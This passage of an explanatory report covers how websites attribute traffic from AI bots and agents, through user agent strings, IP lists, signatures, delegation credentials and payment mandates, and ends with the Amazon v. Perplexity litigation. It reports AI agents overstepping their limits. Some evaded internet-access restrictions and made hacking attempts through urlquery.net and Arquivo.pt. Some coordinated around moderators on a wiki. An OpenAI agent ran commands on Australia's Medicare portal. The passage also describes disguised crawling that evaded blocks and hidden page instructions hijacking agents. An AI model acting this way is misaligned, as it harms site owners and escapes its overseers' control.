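In general, if $q$ is the forged share, $g$ the abuse rate among genuine requests and $b$ the rate among forged ones, the genuine share of the abuse is

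$$\frac{(1-q)g}{(1-q)g + qb}$$

The conclusion holds even if the numbers change quite a lot. If only 1% of requests were forged, about 2% of the abuse would come from genuine requests. If 16.5% were forged but only one forged request in a hundred was abusive, about 5% would. Under the original assumptions, about one genuine request in ten would have to be abusive for genuine requests to account for half the abuse.

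An address check helps, but it has to be very good. Suppose that 95% of genuine requests pass it, whether abusive or not. The result then depends on how many forged requests also pass:

| Forged requests that pass | Abusive requests that pass, genuine | Abusive requests that pass, forged | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79 | 825 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79 | 83 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79 | 8 | 91% |

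A check that stops 99% of forgeries could still leave the owner blaming the wrong party nine times out of ten. A carefully maintained list may well let through far fewer than 1 in 10,000 forgeries, but nobody has published a measurement. A server that reads the wrong entry in X-Forwarded-For could let nearly all forgeries through.

The name's value as evidence also depends on the kind of abuse. Genuine crawlers have no reason to request private keys, so $g$ is close to zero and the name is useless as evidence. But a genuine crawler may routinely read forbidden articles if its operator ignores robots.txt. If half the genuine requests and half the forged ones went to forbidden pages, the name would identify the right company about five times in six. Disputes over scraping are harder to settle than disputes over break-ins because either the genuine crawler or an impostor could plausibly be responsible.

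A website owner may blame an innocent operator for traffic that impostors sent under its bot's name. Kim and colleagues found that impersonation could sometimes explain apparent robots.txt violations by bots that otherwise obeyed the rules. Their logs contained only 684 visits identified as ClaudeBot over about six weeks. If 20 of those had come from impostors opening forbidden pages, ClaudeBot would have appeared to break the rules on about 3% of its visits, even if it had always obeyed them.

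The other mistake is to believe an operator that blames impostors for its own bot's misbehaviour. If the site recorded only the names that bots gave, it can't disprove this claim. If the operator's address list is incomplete, the operator can also disown requests from its unlisted machines. It could support its denial with its own records of outgoing requests, but outsiders would have to trust those records, as they do the site's log.

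### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

The best-known dispute concerns traffic that carried no bot's name. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of undeclared crawling and supported its customers' complaints with an experiment. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily discover. It barred all bots in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity gave details of what the pages contained.

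When Perplexity's declared bot was blocked, Cloudflare saw a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac take over. It kept switching between unlisted IP addresses on different networks. When Cloudflare blocked this visitor too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and lost details from the original pages.

The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped crawling because a rule there disallowed it. When they replaced that rule with a block page, it stopped again, and no disguised crawler made follow-up requests.

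Cloudflare also used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint the disguised client. It counted 3 to 6 million requests a day from this client across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million under the name Perplexity-User. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the client for its customers.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. This is a reasonable objection to the count, because other users of the same automated browser, or other customers of a company that rents out such browsers, could have the same fingerprint. Cloudflare published the Chrome string and the daily totals but not the addresses or requests behind them, so outsiders can't work out how much of the traffic was Perplexity's.

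The reply does much less to explain the test domains. Scanners find new websites, so a few stray visits would prove little, but a scanner wouldn't put the pages' contents into Perplexity's answers. The answers also got worse when Cloudflare blocked the disguised client, which is good evidence that Perplexity was getting the text through it. Another company may have run the client for Perplexity on machines Perplexity didn't own, but the fetches would still have happened because somebody asked Perplexity a question. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that Perplexity obtained blocked pages than it is for the figure of 3 to 6 million.

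Reddit set a similar trap, which gave evidence of where Perplexity got Reddit's text but didn't show that any Perplexity bot had visited the site. PPC Land reports that Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity reproduced its contents within hours. If the post really was closed to everyone else, Perplexity must have got the text by way of Google. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, alleging that they had evaded both its own protections and Google's.

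### Reddit's logs of ClaudeBot

Reddit's suit against Anthropic, filed on 4 June 2025, relies on a bot's name. Anthropic had said in July 2024 that Reddit had been on its crawler's block list since mid-May. According to PPC Land, Reddit alleges that its audit logs show more than 100,000 later visits by ClaudeBot and Anthropic's other automated systems.

Anthropic's statement rules out one innocent explanation, since a crawler obeying the block list would not have visited at all. Either Anthropic's crawler ignored the list or had a fault, or somebody else was using its name. The number of visits doesn't help to distinguish between these explanations. The 100,000 visits average roughly 300 a day over the months between the statement and the lawsuit. One scraper could easily send that many, and so could a large crawler with a small gap in its block list.

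IP addresses would be much better evidence than the bot's name. Anthropic published no list of ClaudeBot's addresses until 2026, so Reddit had no such list to check when it sued. But the address registry had listed Anthropic as the holder of the block 216.73.216.0/22 since June 2024. Anthropic would find it hard to disown a ClaudeBot visit from that block, while a visit from a rented Amazon machine would prove very little. PPC Land doesn't report which addresses Reddit's logs contain, or whether Reddit identified the visits by anything besides the name.

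Even perfect server logs would establish only part of Reddit's case. Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaching contractual terms by training Claude on Reddit content, but a log can show only that a bot downloaded a page, not what happened to the text afterwards. An absence of visits wouldn't clear Anthropic either, because developers can also train on datasets collected by others, such as Common Crawl's. Anthropic's own records would show whether it crawled Reddit and whether it trained on the content. A court can order a company to produce such records, but an ordinary site owner can't.

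### When the agent is genuine but somebody else caused the act

Suppose the site has done everything right and has a valid signature on a harmful request. Meunier and Major are explicit that this leaves open who operates the agent, whether it is benign and whether anyone authorised the request. There are at least five ways in which the operator may not have intended the act:

- **A stolen key.** A thief signed the request, and the operator's machines never sent it. The operator's records should contain no matching request, but only the operator can check them.
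- **A replayed signature.** Somebody copied the headers from an earlier request. A site that stored every signature may find the original. A duplicate is suspicious only if the bot was supposed to use each signature once, since the protocol also lets bots reuse them.
- **A user's order.** The agent did what its user asked. The site sees the agent, while the operator's account records identify the user.
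- **Planted instructions.** The agent read a page on which somebody had hidden commands, and followed them. The victim's log shows only the resulting request. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read beforehand.
- **An outsider's request.** Somebody gave a genuine fetcher a harmful web address, and the fetcher requested it from its own machines. Some attacks fit entirely inside a web address, so the outsider doesn't need to control the fetcher in any other way.

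DataDome's example of an attack sent through ChatGPT's real infrastructure may belong in the last group. A better-documented case involves two public services that fetch pages on request. The outsiders in that case were themselves AI agents.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined records from a security service that opens web addresses to check whether they are dangerous. The team, several of whom work at the research nonprofit Transluce, found tens of thousands of queries that seemed to come from AI agents trying to get around limits on their internet access. Most were for ordinary data, such as Thai drug-enforcement statistics. In three cases, after simpler methods had failed, the agents used the service to try to break into a data provider's website. The public records, which are incomplete, show no sign that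 any of these break-in attempts worked.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages when visitors ask. Agents had used this feature to send requests and retrieve data. In the two services' records, the team found two more crude, failed hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. They found no case of the agents reaching non-public information.

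A government site that looked up the source of a request sent this way would presumably find the archive's real address. This would correctly identify the sender, but the archive had not intended an attack. Blocking the archive would close that route and would also prevent it from saving the site's pages. The records that exposed the agents came from the intermediary services, which publicly log what people ask them to fetch.

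To work out whose agents were responsible, Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts in the first investigation to a group of agents that had been active on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The targets, tactics and timing matched, and much of the activity on both sites collapsed on the same day. They did not link the attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library to that group.

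The link to OpenAI was itself an inference at first. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. About half the accounts had names suggesting a connection with OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. TNW rightly calls this circumstantial, since anyone can choose an account name or rent a Microsoft machine. It gives more weight to the agents' behaviour, such as sharing ways around restrictions and setting up backup pages when moderators deleted their work. But this is better evidence that the visitors were coordinated agents than that they were OpenAI's. OpenAI's public confirmation settled the question, and the later link from the security service to OpenAI also depends on that confirmation.

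### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

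OpenAI itself identified its agent as the source of the Medicare access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. OpenAI found the victim from a record of what its own agent had done, so it didn't need a user agent string, a published address or a signature. In the disputes over Perplexity and ClaudeBot, by contrast, a site starts with a visit and looks for its source. According to Information Age's timeline, Services Australia first learned of the access from OpenAI.

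Almost all of the long delay was on OpenAI's side. The company took 54 days to document the access and another 29 to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI reported the access at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked this inbox once a day and found the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the access nine days after the email. A better inbox would have shortened the delay of nearly three months by only a day or two.

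Outside researchers came close to finding the incident independently. Cable and colleagues published their first investigation on 23 September, the day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, and one of the three hacking attempts they described targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They thought the two incidents probably overlapped, but they date those attempts to 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare access, while Information Age reports that the agent's failed attempt on the institute came before that access. The agent may have gone back, or OpenAI may have had several agents working on similar tasks. The researchers' evidence connects OpenAI's agents with the institute but not with the Medicare portal.

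In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted responsibility, apologised, and said its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. There is little doubt about who did it, but people still disagree about exactly what the agent did.

In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) found that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The internal file names that Albanese mentioned may have been visible in the same code, and the files that the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been temporary chart images that the portal produced for every visitor. If so, the agent may have only followed the site's directions.

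OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which became public a few days later, makes that reading less likely. According to the email, the model had found that the server would run commands sent through the portal's public reporting page. The model had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file and read it back. Open guest access would explain why the model needed no password, but not why it could run commands on the server. The agency's confirmation of a vulnerability also fits the email's account better than that of a website that was merely too open.

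The email may not be complete either. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the claim about credentials. The activity logs of the agent and the portal could together show what the agent took. In late September Martin reported that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

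## Linking an agent to the user or company behind it

OpenAI traced the Medicare access by searching its own records, which a website can't search. By verifying a signature from OpenAI, a site can identify the company behind an agent but not the user who sent it. If one user abuses the site, the owner can only block all of OpenAI's users or none. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of people who order pizza through an AI platform. A site that blocks the platform to stop one attacker also turns away its other customers who use that platform. Muse alone made up more than half of HUMAN Security's October count, so a site that blocks one operator could lose most of its agent customers.

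### Singling out one account

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, treats a hosted agent as an intermediary that hides the user from the site. Its main principle, as reported in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is that sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent as if that user had visited directly.

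One tool that Cloudflare offers for this is the Hashed User ID. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, explains that Cloudflare makes it from the username that a visitor enters on the site. In outline:

$$\text{ID} = \text{Hash}(\text{site}, \text{username})$$

The same username always gives the same ID on one site and a different ID on any other. Suppose Maria and Tom both use Muse to shop at tents.example, and Tom's agent tries 300 discount codes in an hour. Their requests may share IP addresses and a client fingerprint, but their accounts have different IDs, so the shop can block only Tom's. Muse's operator doesn't have to cooperate, or even admit that Muse is an agent.

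The shop could also suspend Tom's account itself. With the ID, Cloudflare can stop the requests before they reach the shop's server and show the account's locations, devices and addresses in one view. Cloudflare doesn't store the username, and according to its *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, its other customers can't see the profile. The shop can presumably still work out that the ID is Tom's, since Cloudflare can pass this kind of data to the shop's server with the request.

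When a website blocks an ID made by hashing a username, the simplest way around the block is to open another account. Making new accounts harder to get, for example by flagging throwaway email addresses, can make this harder. Stolen passwords are a worse problem, because the ID then points to the account's owner and a block punishes them. The ID is also no use against most scraping, because an agent that reads pages without signing in has no username to hash.

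Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take a more general solution to standards bodies. Rijo points out that Cloudflare hasn't named the members.

### Credentials that record a delegation

A username shows whose account an agent is using, but not whether the owner agreed to what the agent is doing. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a site to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They compare this to letting a calendar app read your calendar, which usually works through OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes their proposal as an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with"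 buttons.

A delegation credential for an invented errand might contain:

```
{"user": "maria@mail.example",
 "agent_key": "hGx2...",
 "site": "tents.example",
 "actions": ["search", "buy"],
 "limit": "200 USD",
 "expires": "2026-12-06T08:00:00Z"}
```

Maria approves and signs this record, and her agent shows it to the shop. The agent also signs its request with the private key that matches `agent_key`, so someone who copies the record from a log can't use it without that key.

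Several people have since posted similar drafts to the IETF, which lets anyone post one. *AIP* (April 2026) uses short-lived credentials, which sites check against a registry at every interaction. A later version of *AIP* describes a chain that leads from the agent back to a named person. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025) deals with a more awkward case, in which two agents run inside one program and one uses the other's token.

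The last of these drafts explicitly excludes the safety of the language model. If Maria's agent reads a page with hidden instructions and follows them, its credential stays valid, and the shop still sees a properly authorised agent. The only protection the credential gives in this case is to cap the damage at $200. An attacker can also trick Maria into approving the wrong agent, which then passes every check without the attacker having to break the cryptography.

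Agents that act for a company can also exceed a shared limit together, even when each purchase is within it. For example, a department may be allowed to spend $1,000, and two of its agents may each try to buy something for $600 at the same moment. *Provable Authority* proposes setting aside the money for a purchase before issuing a single-use credential, so that the second purchase fails. The proposed system also checks the company's current record of who may authorise what, which should catch an agent still using the authority of somebody who recently left.

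### Agents that card networks approve

Card companies have gone further than the IETF drafts because they already have contracts with banks and shops. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that an agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the key there. This prevents an agent from using a lookalike domain, because the shop trusts Visa's directory instead of any address the visitor gives.

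Each signature has a tag that tells the shop whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which Cloudflare checks to stop replays. The nonce matters a good deal here, because the signature in Lohe and Allen's sample request lasts an hour and leaves out the method and the body. (The sample also has the ordinary web-bot-auth tag where their own checklist requires `agent-browser-auth`, so a developer who copied it exactly would fail the check.)

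According to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, the agent can also tell the shop whether the customer has an account or has dealt with it before, and can carry payment data. Visa's *Security and Trust* adds that the agent gets a substitute card number that only authorised agents can use, and that cardholders can approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. An impostor would need to pass Visa's vetting, or steal both a registered agent's key and a substitute card number that works with it.

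A registered agent may still buy something nobody asked for. To address this, Mastercard has released an open-source specification for Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the customer's instructions. According to the project's description, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, anyone can trace an agent's actions back to the user's authorisation. Software can enforce limits on the amount, but descriptions of the goods are only informational.

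### One purchase, and who answers for what

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) splits consent into an open mandate, which sets limits in advance, and a closed mandate, which covers one particular payment. Suppose Maria wants a tent for under $200 and goes to bed before her agent finds one. The shop accepts agents registered with her card network.

1. Maria's bank has already put a digital credential on her phone. The agent sends the phone a request containing the proposed limits, and Maria signs them. AP2 suggests OpenID4VP for this step, a protocol for presenting digital credentials. The result is the open mandate, for up to $200 on one card.
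2. The agent visits tents.example with a signature tagged for browsing, and the shop checks it against the network's directory.
3. The agent picks a tent, and the shop confirms a total of $180.
4. The agent produces a closed mandate for $180, which contains a hash of that order. If anyone changes the order, the hash no longer matches.
5. The company that holds Maria's card details, the card network and the shop's payment processor receive the payment mandates. They check that $180 is within the limit, and the payment goes through.

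In the morning, each party has left some evidence:

| Party | Evidence | What the party could be held to |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Maria's credential | Having checked that its holder is Maria |
| Maria | Open mandate | Payments of up to $200 on this card |
| Card network | Directory entry | Having approved this agent |
| Agent's operator | Signed requests | Its agent having visited and placed the order |
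| Shop | Confirmed order | This tent at this price |
| Payment companies | Both mandates | Having refused any payment above the limit |

If the charge is $250, the mandates show that a payment company let through a charge it should have stopped. If the agent buys two tents at $180 each, somebody accepted the same permission twice. This is a known weakness. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a single-use rule to AP2, so that a permission can't be reused when several requests run at once.

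The most likely complaint is harder to settle. Maria gets a child's play tent for $180, and every signature is valid. She may have given vague instructions, the agent may have chosen badly, or the shop may have hidden a command in its product page. Only the records of Maria's conversation with the agent and of what the agent read could show which happened, and the operator has most of them. The mandates narrow the dispute, but who pays for the tent depends on card rules, contracts and the law.

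### Identifying one running agent

An operator that receives a complaint has to find the right agent among perhaps millions of sessions. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. They think IDs make most sense for agents that can take consequential actions, like moving money or contacting people.

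The company that deploys the agent would issue the ID. A site would see the ID and perhaps linked information, such as safety documents or certifications. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares the ID to the process number a computer gives each running program, which lets an administrator stop one program without shutting down the machine. A site could quote the ID to the operator, which could then stop that agent and look up what it had been doing. If OpenAI's agent had carried such an ID in June, Services Australia could have reported the agent the same day, if it had noticed the visit.

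An ID in a plain header is as easy to forge as a user agent string, so the operator's signature has to cover it. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to pick out particular agents and their users.

Instance IDs are useful for investigations but work poorly for bans. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving a new ID to every copy of an agent and every run of a short-lived one, even if it lasts only seconds. If a site blocked a user's agent by its ID, the user's next agent would arrive almost immediately with a different one. For the ban to work, the operator has to link the IDs to the user's account, and the site has to trust the operator to do so.

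### The privacy objection

Linking agents to their users could make the web much less private. Suppose Maria's agent sent the same permanent user ID to every site. A pharmacy, a newspaper and a shop could then combine their records, and once she gave the shop her address, all three could link it to the medicines she bought and the articles she read. Cloudflare wants Web Bot Auth to identify only platforms, because extending it to their users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk".

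People could also lose the ability to read free articles without an account. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) predicts that sites with no good way to limit automated visitors will start asking everyone to sign in. A person can browse an online shop without giving a name, but an agent that sends customer-recognition data may reveal its user's existing account before the user has decided to buy anything.

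One remedy is to give each site a different ID. The Hashed User ID already does this for people who sign in. An operator could do the same for everyone else:

$$\text{ID} = \text{Hash}(\text{operator's secret}, \text{account}, \text{site})$$

The shop and the newspaper would see unrelated codes for Maria, and each could block her separately. The operator could still identify her if a court ordered it to. But the newspaper could link everything she read there, and the operator would know every site she used. Verifiable Intent addresses a different privacy problem by showing each party to a payment only the details it needs.

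Cloudflare's preferred remedy is the anonymous credential. In the simplest version, the AI platform lets each signed-in user collect, say, 100 tokens an hour, and a site accepts each token once. To keep anyone from tracing a token back to the user, the issuer signs it blind. With the signature method RSA, the user's software picks a random token $k$ and a random mask $r$, and sends the issuer $k \cdot r^e$, where $e$ is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer applies its private key $d$:

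$$(k \cdot r^e)^d = k^d \cdot r$$

The software divides by $r$ to get $k^d$, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. (All of this arithmetic is modulo a large number, and real versions encode $k$ first.)

These tokens can't be withdrawn, so an abusive user can still use the rest of the hour's supply. Cloudflare therefore suggests that a user show one credential on the first visit to a site and receive a second one in return. As in PACT, the site can lower the second credential's balance or refuse to renew it. This lets the site ban one user behind a shared agent without learning who that user is.

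This works only as well as the platform's control over accounts, since somebody with ten accounts gets ten credentials. The current schemes also require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so credentials that Cloudflare issues work only on sites behind Cloudflare. Sites may still recognise people by their IP addresses, cookies or the timing of their requests.

The larger drawback is that if nobody can connect a credential to a person, a site can block an attacker but can't help the police find them. That trade-off seems fair for reading articles but bad for moving money, where the parties need to know whom they are dealing with anyway.

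### Agents with no operator to vouch for them

Anyone can run an agent such as OpenClaw on a home computer. The agent may have no company behind it to vet users, sign requests or answer complaints, and the person running it can change its code. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's November proposals mainly cover agents hosted remotely and treat local ones separately.

Schemes that rely on an operator don't work well for agents that people run at home. A home user can publish a signing key, but nobody else vouches for it. Instance IDs have the same weakness, because the person being identified would issue them. Card networks such as Visa approve agents, but someone who has modified an agent at home can't expect them to vet the modified version.

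Schemes that start from the user work better for local agents. The Hashed User ID depends only on the account at the site, so it works whether the agent runs in Meta's data centre or at Maria's home. South and colleagues want delegation credentials to cover local agents too. Maria's bank can confirm her identity without knowing what software she runs. Maria herself would then be responsible for the agent. She should keep the key that signs her permissions on a separate device, such as her phone, because a local agent with access to the key could raise its own spending limit.

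Someone who runs an agent at home could also have it browse through a service that acts as its operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* counts agents as "signed" if the infrastructure or remote browser they use signs their requests. The service would receive complaints about the agent and could close the user's account. But the user would lose some of the privacy and independence that are the usual reasons for running an agent at home.

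If a site's only concern is the cost of serving pages, payment may be enough, because a site that earns a fair price for each page has less reason to care who is reading it. Payment doesn't help if the agent is trying stolen passwords. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that identity is optional in the agent wallets Cloudflare announced on 4 August.

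## Laws and standards that rely on agents identifying themselves

Operators can choose whether to adopt the identity schemes that engineers and card networks have designed. A law could make identification compulsory, but most current disclosure rules concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine, and few cover which company's machine is visiting a website.

### What the rules require

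| Rule | Who identifies what, and to whom | Proof required | If the statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers design AI systems so that people dealing with them know they are AI | No | The provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it tell copyright holders about their crawlers | No | The code is voluntary, but a breach weakens the developer's claim to comply with the AI Act |
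| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to sell something or sway a vote must not deceive people by hiding that it is a bot | No | The use of the bot is unlawful |
| US concept paper on agent identity | An organisation identifies its agents to the systems they use | Yes | No penalty, because the paper only proposes a project |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | An organisation gives each agent an identity and links it to somebody responsible | Left to the organisation | No penalty, because the framework is voluntary |

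None of the five makes it an offence to send a request under the name of another company's bot.

Article 50 and the California law protect people, not web servers. Article 50 would apply if an agent chatted with a shop's human sales assistant, but not if it only loaded the shop's pages. Both laws are concerned with whether a bot is identified as a bot, and the name GPTBot does identify a scanner as one, even when it is false about whose bot it is.

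The EU code comes closest to addressing the problem. Its signatories promise that the crawlers they use to gather training data will obey robots.txt. They also promise to publish information about those crawlers and give copyright holders a contact for complaints. Robots.txt sets rules for crawlers by name, so these promises make sense only if each crawler keeps using the name its operator has published. The promises don't cover an agent shopping for its user. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the crawler promises bind neither company. The AI Act still requires both to have a copyright policy.

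The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its concept paper in February 2026, a month after Singapore's framework. The paper raises questions about how organisations should identify their agents, limit what they can do and record their actions, and it discusses existing standards such as OAuth. Both documents mainly help companies manage their own agents and are much less useful to a website visited by someone else's agent.

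*Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes growing interest in federal and state legislation that would address AI agents directly. So far, the main American dispute over how an agent identifies itself has centered on a 1986 hacking law and a retailer's terms of use.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. Amazon objects that Comet uses the same user agent string as Google Chrome even when the Assistant is in control.

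The two companies had clashed over an earlier shopping feature, which placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop in November 2024. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon noticed Comet in its store in August 2025 and set up a technical barrier on 19 August. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier.

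On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the letter allowed Comet to keep visiting if it identified itself. That permission may have had little practical value. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store, and that the identifying string Perplexity refused to use would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

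Perplexity argues that an agent working for a user needs no identity of its own. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser. Perplexity compared its Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages.

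The Chrome string has a partly innocent explanation. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so makers of new browsers imitate the dominant one. This is why Comet's string would contain the word Chrome, but not why it has no extra label when the Assistant takes over. Google-Agent adds its own name to a Chrome string, and Amazon says other browsers with agents also mark the agents' requests.

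### The rulings

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

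The appeal turned on which computer contacts Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The browser carries them out, which may send Amazon another request.

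Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. They considered the Assistant a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. They also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise people for simply using an AI browser.

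Since the judges found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, they did not have to decide whether using Chrome's name made the access unauthorised. The ruling therefore doesn't establish a right for agents to hide their identity. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers civil wrongs.

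Ropes & Gray warns developers that courts could treat an agent differently if it browses from its operator's servers. Muse's browser appears to run on cloud machines, at least outside its Chrome sidebar, so Meta's computers may be the ones contacting the shop.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the company's case against Perplexity AI, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

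The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by the activity of Perplexity's own servers. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the main fact behind the August ruling.

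### Enforcing identification through a contract

Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public profiles was not unauthorised access. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court still found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

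A contract, however, binds only those who agree to it. When Amazon blocked Muse in September, it told shoppers in a notice that the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". So the person in breach may be a customer who does not know what user agent string the software sends. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, and worries that people could face lawsuits merely for not checking the terms of every site they visit.

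Someone who uses stolen passwords hasn't agreed to anything as the account's real owner. If Amazon treated the owner's agreement as covering everything done in the account, it would first blame the victim of the theft.

### What impersonation does to each kind of rule

If Perplexity agreed to add "Comet-Assistant" to its user-agent string, Amazon could either allow or block the Assistant. If Amazon allowed it, password thieves could copy the name, and Amazon couldn't catch them by checking their IP addresses against a list, because Comet runs on its users' own computers. If Amazon blocked it, thieves would continue to identify themselves as Chrome. The rule would change how honest agents behave, but thieves could still use either name. A cryptographic signature would help, provided Perplexity could keep thieves from getting the private key.

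The same weakness affects the EU code's promise to obey robots.txt, because an impostor's visit can look like a broken promise.

Hacking laws already cover some of what impostors do, and how well they apply may depend on the quality of a site's identity check. Ropes & Gray advise that the CFAA protects data best when the data sits behind a clear barrier such as a login. A filter that admits any bot calling itself GPTBot is a poor barrier because it doesn't authenticate anyone. A signature check is more like a login, so using a stolen key to get past it would probably look more like breaking in. Someone whose scanner downloads an exposed `.env` file might argue, following *hiQ*, that the file was open to everyone, but that argument would not help them if they then used the password inside.

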